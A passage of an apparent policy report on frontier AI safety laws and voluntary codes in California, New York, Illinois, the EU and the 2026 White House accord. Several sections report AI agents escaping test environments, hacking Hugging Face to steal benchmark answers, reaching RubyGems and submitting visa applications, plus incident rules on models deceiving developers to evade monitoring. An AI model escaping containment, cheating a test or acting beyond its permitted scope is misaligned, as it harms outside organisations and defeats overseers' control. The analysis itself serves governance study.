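A $1 million penalty may mean little to a company with billions in revenue, unless the state can prove many violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047's maximum penalties would have been at least ten times as high, though only for violations that caused harm or imminent danger.

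New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. Early versions required outside evaluations and protected whistleblowers, and one would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models in the state. The final law has none of these provisions. CSIS reports that the requirement for outside evaluations met fierce opposition. It also suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards its text once it was final.

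Some in the industry also funded political opposition. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. In November it chose Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, as its first target. The legislature had passed the act in June, too early for the campaign to affect the vote, but the campaign may have strengthened the industry's position while Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the final text, which she signed in December.

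AI companies and their employees also funded supporters of regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that favours AI safeguards. Mission Local reports that Wiener, who was running for Congress, had benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Illinois brings back audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind and the first to require independent audits. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties on frameworks and audits take effect later, according to Wilson Sonsini. The first audits are due from January 2028.

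Opponents of mandatory audits had often argued that too few people were qualified to do them. Representative Daniel Didech, who worked on the Illinois bill, said legislators were comfortable keeping the requirement because small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the work. Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, reports that legislators amended the bill to answer concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the scope of the audit and the protection of company secrets. They also postponed the start from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the law.

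Illinois also requires large developers to send monthly updates to employees who report a concern, and quarterly summaries to directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither measure came from the companies' public safety commitments.

The audits may achieve less than their supporters hope, because they check whether a developer complies with the law, which mostly requires the developer to follow a framework it wrote itself. An auditor could catch an AI company that skipped a promised test but, like the auditors of Responsible Care, could do little if the company had promised too little in its framework.

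### An accident that nobody had to report

The first public accusation under SB 53 depended on how a company's own framework was worded. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. The group argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release, according to Fortune (2026). The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but announced no case.

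The episode shows a weakness in letting companies write the rules they must follow, because the company is usually best placed to explain what a vague promise meant.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to Mission Local, about 700 agents took part. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

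Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. SB 53 lists four kinds of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents may well have been deceptive, and the test was not meant to make them attack a real company. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

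New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so the gap exists in all three states. A shared definition makes compliance easier, but it spreads any mistake in the original law. It seems odd to require proof of a greater catastrophic risk before a company has to report, because officials may need the report to judge the risk.

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible, because its definition included a model acting on its own and a failure of controls. However, the event would have qualified only if it demonstrably raised the risk of serious harm. Because SB 53 requires no audits, OpenAI could also choose whether to allow outside investigators. It let in METR and Redwood Research, another research group, but limited what they could examine. They studied only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess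 whether the company's safeguards had worked.

### The lawsuits rely on other laws

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), he called it one of 80 known incidents and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

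This is the most important case so far about a frontier developer's safety practices, but its main claims do not depend on SB 53. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The state argues that OpenAI endangered the public and misled people by assuring them that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order to stop the harm and fines of $2,500 per violation.

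An earlier suit against OpenAI also relies on other laws. A legal non-profit filed it in September under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports. The non-profit also cites a state law, in force since January, that stops a developer from using the defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The non-profit must show that it was itself injured, and says its staff lost dozens of hours briefing people about the attack.

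These suits support the argument that existing law can enforce some of a company's public statements without a special AI statute, but they also show how slow enforcement can be. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and that, according to the complaint, the company replied with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A law that required fuller incident reports could have given the state earlier access to some of the information it sought.

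By early December 2026, California appeared not to have won any penalties under SB 53. The law had been in force for only 11 months, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Has the law changed the frameworks?

There is little direct evidence that SB 53 has made the companies' frameworks stricter. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for it alongside its older scaling policy. Two months later, Anthropic dropped the scaling policy's general promise to pause, and nothing in SB 53 prevented this. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in 2026 because its agents had escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law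 it once fought*.

Penalties could even encourage companies to promise less, as Google did before the EU's disinformation code gained legal weight. A developer with both a legally required document and a voluntary one could make its bolder promises in the voluntary one, though SB 53 still bans misleading statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. No public evidence shows that a developer has done this deliberately.

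### Did the frameworks enable the laws or limit them?

There is a fairly strong case that the frameworks made these laws possible. They gave legislators a duty that leading companies could clearly meet, and Anthropic's support made it harder to call SB 53 unworkable. The bill's history also supports this, since without frameworks to copy, Wiener might have passed only the measures he started with, on whistleblowers and public computing. The experts' report could have led him to require transparency anyway, but he would have had to work out what developers should disclose.

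On the other reading, the frameworks limited the laws to what companies already did. This mostly fits the record, since legislators kept the requirement to publish frameworks and dropped shutdown powers and checks by cloud companies. But whistleblower protection survived in California and Illinois, although it wasn't in the Seoul commitments. New York also dropped the duty to withhold dangerous models, although companies had promised in Seoul to withhold them.

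Cost and opposition explain these exceptions better than existing practice. Protecting whistleblowers is cheap, while a state order to withhold a model could cost a company a great deal. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its ability to find security flaws. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision, and another company might have decided differently. Developers seem willing to promise restraint as long as they decide when it applies, and they resist letting a regulator decide.

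The frameworks probably made it easier for legislators to accept this compromise, because a law that copied them still looked substantial. But a stricter law would have been unlikely in California in 2025 even without the frameworks, because the governor who had vetoed SB 1047 was still in office and many of the bill's opponents remained influential. The frameworks therefore seem to have shaped what the laws said more than how strict they could be.

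The limit has also changed over time. Illinois added audits within a year of SB 53, before the public knew about the Hugging Face attack. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that stricter rules would protect the company from competitors, the motive one would expect from Denicolò's model. OpenAI also had a more immediate reason to ask, since its own agents had just shown that the law could miss a serious failure.

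## Is the EU's code for general-purpose AI an alternative to law or part of it?

In California, companies made their promises first, and legislators then decided whether to pass a law. The EU passed its AI Act first, in 2024, and a group of experts then wrote a code explaining how developers could comply with the act's rules on general-purpose models. The code came too late to prevent the law, but the act describes these developers' duties in a few broad sentences, so whoever fills in the details has a lot of influence over what the law demands in practice.

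### The duties and the role of the code

Article 53 applies to every company that puts a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks, on the EU market. The company must document the model, give information to firms that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article doesn't specify how thorough the tests must be or how much risk may remain.

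The codes of practice that Article 56 provides for are supposed to answer such questions. According to the consolidated text of the act in *General-purpose AI models*, a developer may rely on a code to show that it complies until a formal European standard is available. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the European Commission, the EU's executive, to assess. A code gives less protection than a standard, because only a company that meets a standard gets a legal presumption that it complies.

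| | Company that signs the code | Company that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under Articles 53 and 55 | Apply | Apply |
| How it shows compliance | Follows the code | Shows other adequate means |
| Contact with the regulator | Can join a taskforce on how to apply the code | Can expect more requests for information |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |

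A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million under the AI Act, whereas California can seek at most $1 million per violation of SB 53. The act's *Article 101*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets the fine. This could lower the fine for a company that tried to keep its commitments and raise it for one that ignored them.

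The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) lists the Commission's powers, which include demanding documents, getting access to models and ordering a company to reduce risks.

### What the code contains

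*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code's three chapters. The transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter sets out ways to meet the act's requirement for a copyright policy. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. They are to write a safety framework, as companies had already promised in Seoul, and report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

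Commitment 8, one of ten in the safety chapter, covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign, and describe in its framework, four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

Suppose a developer fears that its new model could help criminals break into computer networks. The head of research might be responsible for this risk and have to put safeguards in place. A chief risk officer would support that work and monitor the result. Internal auditors would check whether the company's process for managing the risk worked, and a board committee would oversee them all. That way, the person who most wants to release the model would not be the only one judging whether it is safe.

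The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture" in which they take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk.

Commitment 8 goes further than many companies had promised on their own. Internal auditing, for example, was a weak point in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded. But a company could meet much of the commitment by reassigning roles on paper, and outsiders would struggle to tell a healthy risk culture from an unhealthy one. The Commission published its explanation, including a detailed checklist for assigning the four responsibilities, 15 months after the code came out. The checklist should make it easier to catch a company that has done nothing, but it could also lead companies to do only what it lists.

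### Who shaped the text

Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* reports that 13 independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. The experts produced three drafts and missed the original deadline of May 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*.

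Developers had a reason to cooperate. Under Article 56, if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could adopt its own binding common rules. This resembles the background threat in Segerson and Miceli's model, except that failed talks would have led to stricter detail under an existing law. The code came out three weeks before the deadline and may have forestalled binding technical rules written by officials.

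It is hard to say how seriously companies took this threat. The Commission could write its own rules but did not have to, and it had few technical staff. It also wanted the leading developers to sign. A code that OpenAI and Google refused would have looked like a failure, which gave the developers some bargaining power.

The drafts became less demanding in some respects. The second draft, of December 2024, required developers of the most capable models to always assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, of March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of risks for developers to consider and kept four risks on the mandatory list: cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Reporters Without Borders left the process that month because it thought the code did too little to protect access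 to reliable information.

When the final text appeared, five members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator on the act, complained of last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes their letter, in which they objected that most developers had reportedly received the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted on the changes. Companies that follow the final code have to publish summaries of their frameworks only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California's SB 53, which is milder in other respects, requires large developers to publish the framework itself.

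The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, also complained that the code still placed a disproportionate burden on developers. A week before the code came out, the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked the EU to postpone key parts of the AI Act for two years. One of them ran the French AI developer Mistral, which then became one of the first companies to say it would sign the code.

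The changes between drafts are only weak evidence that lobbying softened the law, because first drafts are a poor baseline for codes, as they are for bills. The experts also had a legal reason to make cuts. As Paul, Weiss notes, the code is supposed to help companies meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones", so anything that went beyond the act was open to challenge. But that reason doesn't explain the cuts to public transparency very well, since publishing a framework is one of the easier ways to let others check how a company manages risk. The letter's claim about who saw the final draft is more worrying than any single change, because it suggests that the companies could object at a stage when their critics could not.

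### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reports that 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, had signed the code by 1 August 2025. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, still including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. No major developer had left.

Google signed the code but said that the code and the act risked slowing down AI in Europe. It also worried about departures from EU copyright law and about exposing trade secrets.

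Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said other parts of the act and the code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. It therefore has to show by other means that it complies with the act's transparency and copyright rules.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the act. The members of Parliament objected instead that the code narrowed the act. Both could be partly right, because a code can add paperwork in one place and leave out a risk in another. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that Meta nonetheless promised to work with the AI Office on keeping its approach to compliance practical.

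None of the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, has signed the code either. They can't free-ride as they could on an ordinary voluntary code, because the law binds them whether or not they sign. Refusing to sign may even create more work for them, if they have to persuade the Commission that their own method is good enough.

The law also seems to have kept signatories from leaving. Twitter and Google publicly cut back their commitments under the disinformation code, but no large developer has done so under the AI code, perhaps because the law would still require it to manage systemic risk.

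### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request and can then face a fine.

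Virkkunen said the safety questions did not go to every developer because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Signing a code could soften enforcement in this way, since signatories meet the AI Office in a taskforce that the office chairs. Innes and Sam found similar leniency towards members of the 33/50 programme.

But signing the code has not spared the largest developers from scrutiny by the AI Office. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

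Companies that did not sign the code still seem to be judged against it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in dealings with the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The act itself only requires them to comply with Articles 53 and 55. If Mätzler describes the office's view accurately, the office now uses the code to judge every provider's compliance, including Meta's.

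The European Commission has strong powers on paper. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets it demand as much access to a model as the company's own employees have, including the model's weights and source code. The Commission can order the company to switch off logging so the company cannot see what the evaluators are doing. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalling models.

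The AI Office has far fewer staff than its powers would suggest. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. An office this small has to rely heavily on what companies report about themselves, even if no one intends to be lenient. By early December it appeared not to have fined any developer of general-purpose models.

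### Does the law cover models in testing?

Neither the act nor the code clearly settles whether the Commission can regulate tests of unreleased models, a question raised by the incidents of 2026. The act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lawyers have argued that this leaves the Commission without authority over tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

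The Commission disagrees. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duty to manage systemic risk applies from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. That reading fits the act's purpose, since a model can do damage before anyone sells it. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, points out that the act is a product law, built around the moment a company puts a product on the market.

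Signatories to the code promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. If the Commission is right that the act also applies before release, that promise spells out a legal duty. If the act applies only after release, as critics argue, a developer could break the promise during testing without breaking the act. The code would then be an ordinary voluntary code at the stage when some of the most serious known accidents have happened.

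Incident reporting has worked better in the EU than in California, though not perfectly. Euractiv reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. SB 53 did not require it to notify California. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to report a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The duty to report already applied by then, but the Commission could not enforce it until August.

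### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education or migration, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also delayed the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028. But the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

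The difference may arise partly because the code for general-purpose models was ready and the technical standards for high-risk systems were not. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators partly blamed the late standards for making compliance more burdensome than expected. If the code had also been late, developers could have made the same argument for postponing their duties. This suggests that finishing the code helped the law take effect rather than forestalling it. The evidence is limited, because the duties on general-purpose models had already applied for a year and postponing them would have been awkward anyway.

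The amendments also made the AI Office responsible for supervising AI systems built on a model from the same corporate group, with some exceptions, and AI systems that form part of very large online platforms. The preamble calls for adequate staff but leaves staffing levels to the EU's normal budget process. The Commission does not appear to have revised the code itself since July 2025, and has instead relied on guidance such as the report on Commitment 8.

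### What would show that the code softened the law?

The ideal test would compare the code with what the Commission would have required without one, but those rules do not exist, and no court has yet decided what Article 55 means. Several other kinds of evidence can still help answer the question.

If a signatory followed the code, a serious accident happened anyway, and the AI Office asked for nothing more because the company had complied, that would be a strong sign that the code had become a ceiling on what the law requires. Demanding further safeguards or fining the company would show that the act can still require more than the code. The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could provide the first such case, but only if the Commission publishes enough of its reasoning for outsiders to tell whether the companies had kept their commitments.

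It would also be evidence if the office asked less of signatories than of other companies that behaved the same way. Counting requests would not show this, because signatories include most of the largest developers outside China and so attract more attention. xAI is a slightly better comparison, since it signed the safety chapter but not the other two. If the office accepted xAI's word on safety but questioned it closely on copyright, the signature might explain the difference. But the office might instead care more about copyright or have received more complaints about it.

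Records of the taskforce's discussions could be more informative than either. If companies proposed a narrow reading of a vague commitment and the AI Office adopted it as guidance, the law would become less strict without any change to its text. Researchers could check for this by comparing companies' comments with the guidance that followed.

So far, the best evidence of softening comes from the drafting, where developers seem to have had better access than their critics and some requirements became weaker. Enforcement has not clearly favoured signatories, and companies that refused the code still have to satisfy the regulator. For most purposes the code is therefore part of the law, though for models in testing it may be only a promise. A company that disagrees with the Commission about testing could go to the EU's courts, which ultimately decide what the act covers.

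## Did the 2026 White House accord take the place of federal legislation?

Unlike the EU's code for general-purpose AI, the accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is not backed by a law, and the president who signed it with them opposed one. On the same day, a Republican senator blocked a bill that would have set binding rules for frontier developers. The accord probably did not take the bill's place, since the bill would almost certainly have failed anyway.

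### Federal policy before the accord

Until then, the Trump administration had put more effort into limiting state AI laws than into writing federal safety rules. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, including any that might violate developers' constitutional right to free speech by forcing them to disclose information. Opponents of California's SB 53 could try to use that argument against its disclosure duties.

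An executive order can't override a state law by itself, because federal preemption generally requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. Trump therefore told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, and told his advisers to draft a proposal for Congress.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to stop states from regulating AI development. It also asks Congress to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards instead of creating a new federal body to regulate AI. The proposal includes duties to protect children but would not require developers to test their models for catastrophic risks.

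A law that followed this proposal literally would end the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws without replacing them. States could still enforce general laws, such as those on fraud and consumer protection. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack rests mainly on such laws, so it might survive.

A narrower bipartisan draft in Congress, released around the start of June, would create a federal framework and preempt certain state laws only temporarily, according to the law firm Pillsbury. By then the Justice Department had also joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

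On 2 June Trump signed another order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), this time mainly about cybersecurity. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

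The White House had proposed a 90-day review period. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, it postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive, and the final version cut the period to 30 days. The administration shortened the review even though developers were free to refuse it.

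### What the six companies promised

Some of the companies were asking for more than the accord. In July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating AI. They agreed on independent testing and an American-led body to oversee it, but not on the federal government's role, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under the SEC's supervision. By mid-September the three companies were discussing a standards body, and OpenAI was backing a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

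That month an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI threatened humanity. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk then said that AI development needed to slow down, but Trump pushed back (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

On 29 September Trump had lunch with technology executives and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House. He and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed a document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its wording. Each company promised to:

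1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and make sure that they don't hack into systems;
2. empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
4. put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this.

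The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" and that they would take the steps whether or not a law required them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, for example, had accepted a similar division of responsibilities when they signed the safety chapter of the EU's code. The accord probably required more of Meta, which had refused to sign that code.

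None of the four steps requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or to hold back a model that does badly. The steps also wouldn't directly slow AI development, although the heads of three of the six companies had called for a slowdown earlier that month.

Amazon and Microsoft made the 2023 White House commitments but did not sign the 2026 accord. The accord is therefore narrower than the industry-wide programmes that reduced support for regulation the most in experiments by Malhotra and colleagues.

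### The bill that failed the same day

Also on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main terms, which went well beyond both the accord and the June order:

| | June order | Joint Commitment | Warner's bill |
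|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers that choose to | Six signatories | All frontier developers |
| Government access before release | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | None | At least 45 days |
| Who sets the standards | The government decides which models to cover | The companies | The board |
| Incident reports | None required | None required | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |
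| Legal force | None for developers | None | Enforceable technical standards and security controls |

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked the bill by objecting. Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote if no senator objects. Even if each of the 100 senators had just a 3% chance of objecting, independently of the others, such a request would succeed only about one time in 20. The bill did not yet have a number, and Warner may have wanted mainly to put his opponents on record.

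Cruz objected that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, warned against legislating hastily, and described AI as a race with China. Roll Call does not report that he mentioned the accord, whose text the White House released later that day. He may have known the accord was coming, but he had long favoured preempting state laws.

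The president was another obstacle. Earlier that day Trump had promised not to support calls for "guardrails" on AI. If he had vetoed the bill, its supporters would have needed a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

### Did the accord change anyone's mind?

Johnson's remarks are the best evidence that the accord weakened the case for a law. As speaker, he largely controls which bills reach the House floor. Speaking outside the White House, he praised the industry's "statement of principles", with its "robust internal controls and layers of internal and external review", and did not commit to any legislation. He was plainly using a voluntary code to answer calls for binding law.

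But Johnson had other reasons too. Duball reports that he dismissed the solutions in an earlier House report on AI, saying that technological progress had "rendered [them] obsolete" and that consensus was "elusive". Nothing suggests he would have brought a bill like Warner's to the floor if the companies had signed nothing, especially against the president's wishes.

Other lawmakers seem to have kept their positions. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, came closest to treating the accord as a useful first step. He doubted that one meeting could settle the matter, but thought it might start a process in which the industry decided which "self-imposed" rules it could accept, perhaps with some form of certification. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for mandatory testing before release in an article published that day. Cruz said he was still working on a bill about catastrophic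 risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

New proposals also kept coming. By 9 October, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, had a framework for frontier AI, which Londono (2026) reviewed in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*. The continued drafting suggests that the accord had not satisfied Congress.

The accord may still have made it less embarrassing for Congress not to act. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and AI agents had recently broken into other organisations' systems. Without the accord, Johnson would have had less to tell reporters. That could have mattered if Warner's bill had been close to passing, but it was not.

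The accord also differs from deals such as Germany's 1995 climate declaration, in which a government offered to hold back a law. Trump had no law to hold back, since he had already said he didn't want one. If the companies feared binding rules, they probably expected them from the states, a later Congress or a later president.

### The case for the accord and against it

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was fairly favourable to the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions unanswered. In his review of Cantwell's framework, Londono also argued that a federal law could help both consumers and industry if it preempted state laws. A supporter of the accord can therefore still want Congress to legislate, partly to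 override state laws.

Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies heading for record share offerings would "voluntarily regulate themselves as opposed to maximize the value of that IPO". His doubt is a good reason not to depend on promises, though investors may also punish carelessness. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI had said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. But a company's interest in safety can change with its finances, and outsiders may not notice the change.

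Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said the risks would fall only with strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that lead developers to make unsafe decisions. The accord does little to change those dynamics, because a developer that hires a good auditor still has to worry that a rival will release a better model first.

In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies decide how much oversight they get. The history of Responsible Care supports his argument, since outside certification did not noticeably reduce chemical plants' emissions. An AI auditor can likewise confirm that a company's controls are "operating as intended" without showing that those controls are sufficient.

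The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concluded that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. Existing consumer law might provide a little binding enforcement. If a signatory falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls, the FTC could accuse it of deception, but a first offence would usually carry no civil penalty.

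### A task force and the first deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Soon afterwards there was an accident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that this led to the task force's first "action".

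The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This went beyond the accord, whose four steps do not include reporting to the government. But without a law behind it, the task force has no obvious way to punish a company that does not report an incident.

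On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for the promises they had made in September. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| What each company will do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
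| Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That seems right, because a company that has no auditor in January will have broken a specific promise. But the agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire one on 31 December and keep its promise even if the auditor had reported nothing a year later. The last item is even weaker, because a company only has to aim to hold a meeting.

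### Why did the promises become firmer?

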